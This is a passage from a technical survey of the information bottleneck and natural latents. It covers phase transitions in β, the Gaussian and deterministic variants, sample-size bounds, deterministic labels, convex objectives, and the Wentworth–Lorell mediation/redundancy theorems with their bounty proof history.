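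When only 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, the maximal-correlation bound rises from 2 to about 23. Noise in the target also raises the threshold. Wu and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels on images of handwritten 0s and 1s, then trained neural networks to tell the digits apart using an approximation of the bottleneck objective. The networks did no better than guessing below β = 3.25, and their accuracy rose sharply above it. With more noise, the transition could occur at values as high as β ≈ 500.

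If the two digits were equally common and perfectly distinguishable, the squared correlation between the true digit and the noisy label would be 0.36 and the threshold would be about 2.8, so the networks started to learn somewhat later than the ideal summary would. The approximations in the training objective may explain the delay. Wu and colleagues also note that a model's limited capacity makes the target look noisier than it is.

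Later critical values occur where the best summary begins to make finer distinctions. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) locates them using the maximal correlation that remains between X and Y once the current summary is known, and compares the predicted values with the jumps seen when training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In the clinic example, suppose we know that a patient is in the high half. The prediction is either 0.9 or 0.8, with a variance of 0.0025. Dividing this variance by 0.85 × 0.15 gives a squared correlation of 0.0196, so the high label should split at β = 1/0.0196 ≈ 51.

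The true value is slightly lower, about 50.3. Between 50.3 and 51, a small disturbance to the split dies out, although a better summary exists in which a rare third label has a clearly different prediction. The test with C(r) detects this better summary, since C is just above 1 at β = 50.5 and r = 0.865. The gain is too small to matter in practice, but the example shows that the iteration can pass every stability test and still be at the wrong solution.

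### Gaussian variables

Chechik and colleagues solved the Gaussian case in 2005, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate their result. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the best T is also Gaussian. When X and Y are single numbers, T is X plus independent Gaussian noise, and β controls the amount of noise.

The curve follows from two facts. Gaussian variables with squared correlation ρ² share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so a summary with I(X;T) bits has a squared correlation of 1 − 2^(−2I(X;T)) with X. Along the chain T–X–Y, squared correlations multiply. If X and Y have squared correlation r, then

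I(T;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − r(1 − 2^(−2I(X;T)))).

For r = 0.8, the full X gives 1.16 bits about Y:

| I(X;T) in bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(T;Y) in bits | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| β | 2 | 5 | 17 | 65 | no limit |

After the first few bits, each further bit cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. The loss never reaches zero, because every value of X gives a different prediction for Y. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore X itself, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. This makes exact sufficiency useless as a compression target here, although 3 bits keep 96% of the information.

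To construct the summary, one needs the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in T, which is (βr − 1)/(1 − r). It is 3 at β = 2 and 15 at β = 5. It reaches zero at β = 1/r = 1.25, and below that value the best T is pure noise. (The multiplier for X that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy print lacks a square root. Without it, their formula for I(X;T) does not follow.)

When X and Y are vectors, the solution uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of X's coordinates most strongly correlated with combinations of Y's. Each combination enters the summary at a critical value of β, equal to one divided by its squared correlation. In Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's example, the squared correlations are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the four combinations enter at β ≈ 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. The summary gains a dimension at each of these points, but the tradeoff curve stays smooth.

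### Hard groupings and the deterministic bottleneck

A noisy label is often inconvenient. A nurse would rather have a fixed list of which symptoms get which colour. Strouse and Schwab changed the objective to

H(T) − β I(T;Y),

which charges for the entropy of the label instead of the information it carries about the input. The difference between the two charges is H(T|X), the randomness in the label once the input is known. The original objective makes this randomness free, and the new one makes it costly.

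The best rule under the new objective is a hard grouping. Strouse and Schwab derived this by adding a weight α to the randomness term and letting α shrink to zero, but they noted that the limit of the solutions need not solve the limiting problem. For finite tables, the result follows more directly from concavity. As a function of p(t|x), the entropy H(T) is concave and I(T;Y) is convex, so the objective is concave. A concave function over a set of probability tables has a minimum at a corner, and the corners are the rules without randomness.

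In the corresponding algorithm, each input goes to the label with the highest score,

log₂ p(t) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)),

and the program then recomputes p(t) and p(y|t) and repeats. For the clinic, the best summary goes from the constant to the high/low split and then to the four pairs as β rises. The noisy solutions in between are gone, and so are the points of the curve that they supplied.

Strouse and Schwab compared the methods on random tables with 256 inputs and 32 target values. The hard groupings were nearly as good as the noisy ones when judged by the original objective, and much better when judged by H(T). The original algorithm sometimes produced labels with more entropy than the input, because at low β it scattered every input evenly over all the labels. Such a label carries no information about the input, so I(X;T) is zero, as it is for a constant. The deterministic algorithm was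 also about two to five times faster in all their tests.

It gets stuck more easily than the original algorithm, however. Suppose each of the clinic's eight patterns starts with its own label, as in Strouse and Schwab's runs. Patterns with equal predictions can merge without losing predictive information, leaving the four pairs. All four labels are then equally common, and each pattern's label fits it perfectly, so no pattern ever moves again, whatever β is. At β = 10 the result scores −2.05, while the split would score a better −2.90. The original algorithm avoids this problem at β = 10 because the labels within each half drift to the same prediction.

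The agglomerative bottleneck of Slonim and Tishby, an older method, avoids this trap. It starts with one label per input and repeatedly merges the two labels whose merger loses the least information about the target. In the clinic example, it would first merge equal patterns with no loss, then the 0.9 and 0.8 groups, then the 0.2 and 0.1 groups, losing 0.007 bits in each of the last two steps. The method is greedy and cannot undo a bad merger. Trying a few mergers after the deterministic algorithm stops combines the two methods with little extra computation.

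Whether to measure a summary by I(X;T) or H(T) depends on what the summary is for. At β = 2.5, I(X;T) for the noisy split is 0.541 bits, but a single patient's label still takes one binary digit. The lower figure is attainable only by encoding many patients together. For that case, Pichler and Koliander (2018) proved in *Information Bottleneck on General Alphabets* that I(X;T) is the right measure, because a code for a long list of inputs can use about I(X;T) bits per input and keep about I(T;Y) bits per target, and no code can do better than the curve. Their proof also covers continuous variables, including the Gaussian case.

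The deterministic version is better when a person has to read and name the groups, or when a system stores one label per item. The original version is better for computing the theoretical limit, for coding many items together, and for continuous summaries, where the deterministic objective fails because H(T) can fall to minus infinity.

### Estimating the curve from a sample

Shamir and colleagues worked out how far I(X;T) and I(T;Y) can be from their true values when people compute them from the observed frequencies in a sample of m cases. Their Theorem 1 concerns a summary rule that someone fixed before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in I(T;Y) is at most

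(3|T| + 2) · ln m · √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2m) + ((|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4)/m

in natural units (one natural unit is 1.44 bits), where |T| and |Y| are the numbers of labels and target values. The number of inputs does not appear, and the number of target values matters only in the second term, which shrinks quickly. The bound thus depends mainly on the number of labels. One can estimate the value of a short summary from far fewer cases than the whole table of X and Y would need.

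The bound is very loose in practice. For the high/low split with 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 3.7 bits in a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit. With a million patients, the allowed error falls to 0.24 bits, and with a hundred million, to 0.03. The usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of 0.03 bits with 1,000 patients. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales, but the large-sample approximation gives a better estimate of its size.

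The same approximation shows how hard it is to detect gains on the flat part of the curve. The second bit of the clinic's summary adds 0.014 bits of relevant information, and with 1,000 patients the standard error of that difference is 0.006. The estimate is also 0.001 bits too high on average, because it counts random variation in the frequencies as information. A hospital with 200 patients could not tell whether the second bit added any information.

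Theorem 1 no longer applies if the same sample was used to choose the rule. Shamir and colleagues prove other bounds that hold for all rules at once, including one chosen on the same data. These bounds are tighter for rules that treat inputs more alike, and they fall to zero when the label is independent of the input. The simplest version, though, again depends on the number of inputs, through a factor of √(|T||X|). It is therefore better to choose the rule on one half of the data and measure it on the other, where Theorem 1 applies.

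Splitting the data matters most when inputs rarely repeat. If every photograph in a collection is unique, each observed p(y|x) is 0 or 1, so the photograph appears to determine its label. The estimate of I(X;Y) then equals the entropy of the labels, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin, and the estimated curve becomes piecewise linear.

One also has to decide how many labels to allow. Shamir and colleagues cite a proof that the best solution at a given β never needs more labels than there are inputs. Hirche and Winter (2020), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, give |X| + 1 as the number that suffices for every point on the curve. For photographs this is far too many to compute with, so they looked for a bound that depends only on the target. They showed that (2/ε)^|Y| labels are enough if one accepts a loss in I(T;Y) of at most

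2ε log₂|Y| + (1 + 2ε) h(2ε/(1 + 2ε)),

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The proof rounds every prediction to the nearest member of a fixed list that leaves no prediction more than ε away, and then bounds the information lost by rounding.

For a yes-or-no target and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 40,000 labels and guarantees a loss of at most 0.16 bits. Both bounds are loose. A yes-or-no prediction is a single probability, so every prediction is within 0.01 of one of the 50 values 0.01, 0.03, and so on up to 0.99. With ten target values and ε = 0.1, the general formula requires about ten trillion labels. Hirche and Winter point out that real data sets often need far fewer, because the number needed depends on how many distinct predictions there are. If every photograph belongs to exactly one of ten classes, there are only ten distinct predictions, and rounding loses nothing.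 The clinic has four distinct predictions, so computing its whole curve exactly requires at most five labels.

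## Checking whether the target is a function of the input

If every photograph in a collection belongs to exactly one class, the class Y is a function of the photograph X, or equivalently H(Y|X) = 0. The tradeoff curve then has the same simple shape whatever the photographs show, and computing it gives only H(Y). Checking whether H(Y|X) = 0 is therefore worthwhile before interpreting a curve.

Class labels in machine-learning datasets are usually a function of the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, give two reasons. The input may fully determine the class, or each input may occur only once in the data, so that even an unreliable label appears to be determined by the input. Exceptions include data in which several annotators label the same item and disagree, and the artificial task in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby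 built noise into the target.

### A straight line and a corner

Suppose patterns 1 to 4 in the clinic always meant disease and patterns 5 to 8 never did. Half the patients would still be sick, so H(Y) would still be 1 bit, but knowing the pattern would now remove all of that uncertainty.

For any summary T, I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), by the data-processing inequality, and at most H(Y). Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that when Y = f(X), the best summaries reach the lower of these two limits. Their proof uses a family of summaries T_α, where T_α equals Y with probability α and otherwise equals a constant, which we can treat as a blank.

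A reader of T_α learns H(Y) bits about the target when the label appears and nothing when it doesn't, so I(T_α;Y) = αH(Y). To find the information about the input, we can use an identity that holds whenever Y = f(X):

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The last term is zero for T_α, because for someone who knows the label, only the coin toss remains. Hence I(X;T_α) = αH(Y) as well. As α goes from 0 to 1, the summaries trace a line of slope one from the origin to the corner (H(Y), H(Y)). Beyond the corner I(T;Y) cannot rise, so the curve is flat. The full formula is

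largest I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y)).

In the modified clinic, the curve rises to 1 bit and then stays there up to the 3 bits of the full pattern. (Kolchinsky and colleagues use the label 0 as their constant. If 0 is also one of the classes, the information is no longer exactly αH(Y), but the summaries still lie on the sloping line.)

### Half a bit of a diagnosis

The nurse in the modified clinic can produce a half-bit summary by tossing a coin for each patient and writing down the correct diagnosis after heads and nothing after tails. She could also write a diagnosis for every patient and deliberately get 11% of them wrong. Both summaries carry half a bit about the pattern and half a bit about the disease, so both are optimal.

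Neither is a coarser concept than the diagnosis. By the identity above, a summary on the sloping line has I(X;T|Y) = 0, so it contains nothing about the patient beyond the diagnosis. With a yes-or-no target, the only coarser version of the diagnosis is a constant, so every summary strictly between the two ends of the line is partly random.

In the original clinic, the best rule beat random erasure by making more of its errors on patients whose target was less certain. In the modified clinic, the target is equally certain for every patient, so concentrating errors on particular patients gives no advantage.

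This undermines a popular reading of the curve as a hierarchy of abstractions, from coarse at the left to fine at the right. It does fit some problems, such as Gaussian vectors, whose components enter the summary one at a time. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies a similar reading to gene regulation. It varies the number of filters that make up the summary instead of β, and interprets the sharp rises in information between plateaus as a discrete hierarchy of relevant features. In its simple repression example, the information levels off at two filters, the same as the number of transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) in the system.

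Hard class labels give no such order. Kolchinsky and colleagues use the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where one might expect border collies to merge with golden retrievers long before they merge with teapots. If the classes are equally common, merging them in pairs leaves 500 groups and 8.97 bits, whether or not the paired classes are similar. Erasing one label in ten at random gives almost the same point on the curve.

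The bottleneck compares photographs only by the labels they predict. When each photograph has one certain label, merging collies with retrievers loses one bit per affected photograph, and so does merging collies with teapots. If annotators instead mistake a fifth of the collies for retrievers and a fifth of the retrievers for collies, merging the two breeds loses only 0.28 bits per photograph. Merging collies with teapots still loses a full bit, so the two breeds would merge first. A hierarchy can therefore emerge when the predictions for different classes overlap. Hard labels remove this overlap, so a hierarchy of hard classes requires another source of similarities.

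### Why sweeping β fails

The usual sweep through many values of β cannot trace this curve. When Y = f(X) and β is above 1, the two limits give

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ −(β − 1) I(T;Y) ≥ −(β − 1) H(Y).

The summary T = Y attains the final value, and only summaries at the corner do. A β of 1.01 and a β of 1,000 therefore have the same solution. At β = 1, the objective is I(X;T) − I(T;Y), which is zero along the sloping line, so the constant, the full label and every erasure summary between them are equally good. Below β = 1, only summaries that carry no information are optimal. The curve's slope at a solution must match 1/β, and this curve has only two slopes, 1 and 0.

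This is convenient for someone who wants the corner, where T = Y is the minimal sufficient statistic. Any β above 1 gives this statistic exactly, whereas no finite β did in the original clinic. At the corner, T is also a natural latent for X and Y, since X and Y each determine T and are independent given T.

The deterministic bottleneck, which penalizes H(T) instead of I(X;T), has the same problem. Erasure summaries are no longer optimal because blanks add entropy to the label, but every β above 1 still returns T = Y. At β = 1, all groupings of whole classes tie, including those that combine unrelated classes such as collies and teapots.

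Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the sweep on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained networks to predict the digit from a noisy two-number summary of the image, with a penalty on an estimate of I(X;T), and kept the best of 20 runs at each setting. They found only three kinds of solution. Without the penalty, the summary kept about 11.5 bits about the image. With a light penalty, the summaries formed ten tight clusters, one for each digit, close to the corner at 3.3 bits. With a heavier penalty, they collapsed into a single cluster. This collapse happened at a β of about 2.2 instead of 1, which Kolchinsky and colleagues attributed to imperfect estimation and training.

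### The squared and convex objectives

To reach the points in between, Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed squaring the compression term. In the notation used here, one minimises

I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y).

On the sloping line both mutual informations equal r, so the objective is r² − βr, which is smallest at r = β/2. For a balanced yes-or-no label, β = 1 gives half a bit, and any β of 2 or more gives the full bit. The r² term grows faster as r increases, while βr grows at a constant rate, so the two rates match at only one value of r for each β. Sweeping β therefore now reaches different points along the line.

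Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that squaring is one option among many. Any function u that is increasing and strictly convex will do in the objective

u(I(X;T)) − βI(T;Y).

They also worked out which β gives which point on the curve. At the point where I(X;T) = r, the curve has slope F′(r) and β = u′(r)/F′(r). When Y = f(X), the slope before the corner is 1, so β = u′(r). For example, with u(r) = e^r, a summary that keeps half a bit about X requires β = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. So one can choose the size of the summary first, compute β from it, and solve the problem once.

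For curves of unknown shape, they suggest u(r) = e^(η(r − r*)) with a large η, which penalises a summary steeply once it passes the desired size r*. With η = 200 and a desired size of 2 bits on MNIST, the formula gives 1.974 bits, and changing β by a factor of eight changes the result only to 1.963. This steepness also makes the curve harder to draw, because most values of β then lead to nearly the same point. If u is too close to a straight line, the original problem returns.

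In the MNIST experiment, the squared objective reached intermediate points. As the penalty grew, the ten clusters became six, then three, then one. The three-cluster solution had the digit 1 in one cluster, the digit 7 in another and the remaining eight digits in the third. With equally common digits, clusters of four, three and three would have scored higher on the squared objective. Other runs with the same penalty grouped the digits differently. The clusters appeared because the network could only add Gaussian noise to its summary, which ruled out random erasure. The squared objective makes each point on the line reachable, but it gives all summaries at a given point the same score. Someone who already knows f can reach every point on the line without optimisation, by erasing labels.

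### Labels that are nearly determined

A few label errors bend the line slightly. If 1% of the diagnoses in the modified clinic are wrong at random, the best summary is a constant up to β ≈ 1.04. It carries half a bit about the pattern at β ≈ 1.06, 0.9 bits at 1.17 and 0.998 bits at 2. In principle a sweep over β can now find every point on the curve, but nearly all of them lie in a narrow band that steps of 0.5 would miss. Random erasure is no longer optimal, but it comes close. At half a bit about the pattern, it keeps 0.460 bits about the recorded diagnosis, compared with 0.477 for the best summary.

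Kolchinsky and colleagues proved a general version. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the actual joint probabilities and those of a case where Y = f(X), with the same p(x) and ε at most ½. Define

γ = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂|Y|.

For β above 1, the best summary then has I(X;T) between H(Y) − γβ/(β − 1) and H(Y) + γβ. With 1% of diagnoses wrong, ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.44 bits. At β = 2, the theorem's bounds are 0.12 and 1.88 bits, while the true value is 0.998. The theorem guarantees that solutions approach the corner as errors become rarer, but its bounds are too loose to show how close they are in a given dataset.

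In practice, a small change in β may change the summary a lot. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) calls this a notorious issue and gives medical decision systems as an example of where small parameter changes should not make the representation jump. On the exact curve, I(X;T) jumps only where the curve has a straight segment. Where the curve is nearly straight, I(X;T) appears to jump unless the steps in β are very small. An optimiser can cause a jump anywhere by moving from one local solution to another.

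Noisy labels can also make a network learn classes in an order that has little to do with abstraction. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* reports an experiment with four MNIST digits in which the experimenters corrupted the labels of some classes more than others. As β rose, the networks learned the classes with the most reliable labels first and the noisiest last. The added noise determined this order, so different noise could have reversed it.

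The same paper conjectures that the number of transitions in a classification problem is at most the number of classes minus one, and its algorithm predicted nine for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. This can't be a general limit on how often a summary gains labels, because the original clinic has only two target values and its best summary gains labels at β = 2 and again near β = 50. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues also saw jumps on MNIST, even with the convex objectives. They found that the plateaus between jumps matched the number of clusters in the summary, but had no proof of the connection.

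### Making the check

For a finite table of known probabilities, the check only requires inspecting p(y|x). If every entry is 0 or 1, the curve is the line and corner described above. If every entry is positive, as in the original clinic, the rising part of the curve has no straight segments, according to a result that Kolchinsky and colleagues cite. Small positive entries still require fine steps in β.

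If a table has some zeros, an ordinary sweep may work or fail. Suppose the diagnoses in the modified clinic are perfect, but 30% of them are missing at random, and "missing" counts as a third value of the target. The pattern no longer determines the target, but the curve still rises in a straight line, with slope 0.7, so an ordinary sweep fails here too.

When inputs never repeat, observed frequencies cannot show whether the target is a function of the input. In TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for, "What is a fear of parasites?" is in the entity class, though Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues note that it could equally belong with descriptions and abstract concepts. Collecting several labels per item would reveal the ambiguity. A classifier's probabilities on examples outside its training set can also help, if they are well calibrated.

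Wu and colleagues offer a test based on the value of β at which a model starts to learn. If Y = f(X), this threshold should be 1, so a higher threshold suggests that the labels are noisy or the classes overlap. A small model can also have a higher threshold. On the digits 0 and 1, their networks with 128 units per layer started to learn at a higher β than those with 512. The MNIST networks that collapsed below β = 2.2 had labels fully determined by the input, so a high threshold is weak evidence of noise.

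An initial slope of exactly 1 does not prove that the input determines the whole target either. Suppose pattern 1 always indicates measles and no other pattern does, while the remaining patterns give only partial evidence about which of several other diseases a patient has. A summary that records only whether the patient has pattern 1 carries as much information about the disease as about the pattern, so the curve starts with slope 1 and bends later. The length of this first segment is the entropy of the most detailed variable that can be computed from either X alone or Y alone. When Y = f(X), that variable is Y itself, and the segment runs to the corner.

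## Stating approximation with a fixed threshold

A summary T is approximately sufficient at a fixed threshold ε if it loses at most ε bits of X's information about Y:

I(X;Y|T) ≤ ε.

The full input passes the test at every ε, so the threshold must be combined with a preference for smaller summaries. Even then, there may be no single best summary. In the clinic at ε = 0.01, we can merge the 0.9 and 0.8 patients and keep the 0.2 and 0.1 patients apart, or the other way round. Each grouping has three labels and loses 0.007 bits. Neither is a function of the other, and any grouping that is a function of each loses at least 0.014 bits and so fails. No passing grouping is therefore a function of all the others, whereas an exact minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

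Work on natural latents, the most developed use of thresholds in the theory of abstraction, recovers approximate uniqueness by adding another condition.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, treat X and Y as two observable parts of the world and look for a latent variable T that satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: X and Y are independent given T, up to an error of I(X;Y|T).
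- Redundancy: X alone determines T, and so does Y alone, up to errors of H(T|X) and H(T|Y).

If all these errors are small, T is an approximate natural latent. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two separated chunks of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other.

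The mediation condition is approximate sufficiency. The redundancy condition is new, and it excludes many sufficient summaries. The clinic's high/low split has a mediation error of only 0.014 bits, but knowing only the diagnosis leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the split. A constant is perfectly redundant, but its mediation error is the full 0.405 bits.

An exact natural latent requires some function of X that always equals some function of Y, with X and Y independent given their shared value. Few distributions allow this. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out that imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables never do, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) adds that 1% noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. An approximate one can survive the noise. When 1% of the diagnoses in the modified clinic are wrong, the high/low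 split still mediates exactly between pattern and recorded diagnosis, and its redundancy error is 0.081 bits.

### Any mediator nearly determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two latent variables that may come from different models. Let M be a mediator, and let R be a variable that one can nearly read off X alone and nearly read off Y alone. Then

H(R|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

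If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, M determines R to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

The idea is that X and Y both contain R, so R is part of what they share, and everything they share has to go through M. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an alternative that uses only entropies, and an argument of that kind takes two steps. The uncertainty about R given M splits into the part that X would remove and the part that would remain:

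H(R|M) = I(R;X|M) + H(R|M,X).

The last term is at most H(R|X), because knowing M as well can only help. For the other term, adding Y alongside R can only increase the information about X, so

I(R;X|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + I(R;X|M,Y) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(R|Y).

Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, every other mediator nearly determines it, and it nearly determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore approximately the smallest mediator and approximately the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same X and Y also nearly determine each other.

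*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of M equals R with high probability. It does for variables with finitely many values. By a standard inequality, the best guess of R from M is wrong with probability at most H(R|M)/2, with entropy measured in bits. If H(R|M) is 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time.

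### Translating between two agents

Two models can make the same predictions but have very different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Wentworth and Lorell connect it to translation between people and AI systems, and to whether scientific concepts survive a change of theory.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X and Y but explain them with different latent variables, A and B. In each agent's model, the latent variable mediates between X and Y. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever mediator Bob uses. She has this guarantee exactly when A is a natural latent.

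One direction follows from the theorem, with A as the redundant variable and B as the mediator. For the other direction, Bob could use either X or Y as his latent variable. He could use X because someone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y from it, and the same holds for Y with the roles swapped. A guarantee that covers both choices requires A to be a function of X and a function of Y, which makes A redundant. We also need to assume that A mediates, because otherwise Alice could use a constant, which is a function of anything.

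Alice can check the conditions on her own model without seeing Bob's. This is useful to a scientist who wants concepts that will carry over into a future theory. But that theory has to make the same predictions about X and Y, and its latent variables have to explain the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, since the theorem doesn't provide that translation.

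### How errors add

The three terms in the theorem are an instance of a general rule. A diagram of arrows between variables represents a factorisation of their joint distribution in which each variable depends only on those with arrows into it. Wentworth and Lorell measure a diagram's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram implies. This divergence is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each variable.

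If several diagrams fit approximately and are compatible with the same ordering of the variables, one can take each variable's incoming arrows from any of them. The error of the combined diagram is at most the sum of the original errors. For example, suppose I(A;B) = 0.02 bits, so A and B are almost independent, and I(A;C|B) = 0.03 bits, so C depends on A almost entirely through B. Treating both approximations as exact gives an error of 0.05 bits. The bound is often looser than in this example, because the sum also includes errors from parts of the diagrams that the combination does not use.

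Another rule covers variables that are almost functions of others. If X determines R up to H(R|X) bits, one can attach an extra copy of R to X in any diagram, and the error grows by at most H(R|X). To prove their theorem, Wentworth and Lorell start from the diagram in which M points to X and Y, then use this rule twice to attach one copy of R to X and another to Y. In the resulting diagram the two copies are independent given M, which is possible for identical copies only if M determines them.

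Errors also accumulate when agents pass a concept along. If each of ten successive translations leaves up to 0.12 bits of uncertainty, the bound for the whole chain is 1.2 bits. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no concept, which never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty. A threshold that is acceptable for one step may be too loose for a long chain.

### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, records the median (whichever side came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. Under the prior, the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. X is the first batch of flips, Y is the second, M is the bias and R is the median of the first batch.

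The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(R|X) is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median, but not always, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate H(R|Y) as 0.058 bits. As a rough check, they note that a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 on either side, so the median is uncertain by about one bit for about 6% of biases.

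The general bound, ε_med + 2ε_red, limits the uncertainty about the median given the bias to 0.12 bits. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, keeping them separate halves the bound to 0.058 bits. A normal approximation puts the true value at about 0.041 bits, and someone who knew the bias would guess the median wrong about 1.3% of the time. The bound is therefore fairly tight here. All these errors shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many flips.

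In the example, neither the mediator nor the redundant variable is a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit, so the median's mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of flips determines a real number exactly, so its redundancy error is infinite. Rounding the bias gives a variable between these two. Finer rounding accounts for more of the shared information but creates more boundaries at which the two batches can disagree.

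### Many observables

Mediation and redundancy extend to any number of observables. The mediation error then includes every dependence among the observables that remains given the latent, so it tends to grow as observables are added. Redundancy requires each observable to determine the latent by itself, which is a strong requirement when an observable is small.

Wentworth and Lorell count 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as redundant because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the bias. This condition is weaker than the one they define, which applies to each observable alone, since a single roll reveals very little about the bias. Their error bound also grows with the number of observables, so they recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. With two observables, leaving one out is the same as using one alone, so the two conditions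 match. The bias still needs rounding, as it does for the coin.

Grouping can't increase either error, because it removes the dependences inside each group from the mediation error, and a whole group determines the latent at least as well as any of its members.

The improvement can be large. Suppose ten instruments each report whether a valve is open, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the valve is equally likely to be open or closed, one instrument leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Applying the theorem to two single instruments and an exact mediator gives a bound of 0.94 bits, barely below the initial 1 bit. Five instruments together leave 0.043 bits, so two groups of five give a bound of 0.086 bits.

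### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Earlier work on natural latents used a more lenient form of redundancy, with errors I(T;X|Y) and I(T;Y|X) in place of H(T|Y) and H(T|X). In this **stochastic** version, Y only has to give nearly all the information about T that X and Y give together, even if it does not determine T. The **deterministic** version, defined above, implies the stochastic version because I(T;X|Y) is at most H(T|Y).

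If we append an independent coin toss to a natural latent, its stochastic errors don't change, but both of its deterministic redundancy errors rise by one bit. The stochastic version therefore gives a weaker guarantee of translation. As *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains, Alice's latent in this version is a function of Bob's latent and independent noise.

In the stochastic version of Carol's coin example, the bias has a redundancy error of about half a bit per batch instead of an infinite error. Longer batches do not reduce this error, because doubling the number of flips always adds about half a bit of information about an unknown bias. The total stochastic error is about 1 bit.

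To get a deterministic latent, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sixteen equal ranges and record which range contains the first batch's frequency of heads. This latent has a mediation error of about 0.6 bits and a redundancy error of about 0.7 bits, for a total of 1.3 bits. Making the latent deterministic adds little error here. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) asked whether the existence of an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies the existence of a deterministic one that is almost as good.

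### The invalid proof and its replacement

For exact natural latents, the answer is yes. An exact natural latent exists only if the joint probability table splits into separate blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block. The block label is then a deterministic natural latent, and any other exact natural latent is this label plus irrelevant noise.

Wentworth and Lorell offered the bounty for the approximate case in April 2025. That August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most about nine times as large as the stochastic latent's. They first resampled the latent, replacing it with a fresh draw from its distribution given one observable. They then looked for a latent for which reducing any error would increase another, and showed that merging some of its values made it deterministic.

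The resampling step relied on an earlier claim that resampling raises the errors by at most a constant factor. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the claim was false, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. They switched to deterministic latents in their September 2025 paper partly because of this result. The paper's theorems don't depend on the proof, but for the next year nobody knew whether the switch had excluded cases that the stochastic version covered.

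Gillen and Harwood kept working on the problem, and Harwood reported a partial result in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. Any latent that is a function of the observables X and Y has redundancy errors of at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y). This result helps little with the problem unless X and Y nearly determine each other.

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, announced a new proof on August 11. It states that there is a universal constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values, some function G of X and Y satisfies

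I(X;Y|G) + H(G|X) + H(G|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|T) + I(T;X|Y) + I(T;Y|X)]

for every latent T. Lorell proved this for C = 1,771. He used language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and he described the result as unfit to present in prose.

A machine-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. Before the announcement, one commenter on the post had written their own formal version of the conjecture without AI. Lorell's files, with a little connecting code, proved that version too, and the proof passed a checker designed to resist cheating. This is good evidence that the theorem is true and that its formal statement matches what Lorell intended.

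Contributors quickly reduced the constant to 698 and then, by late August 2026, to 96. The comments include an independent reconstruction of the proof for 698, but none for 96. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.838, but a commenter has since raised the lower bound to 1.948.

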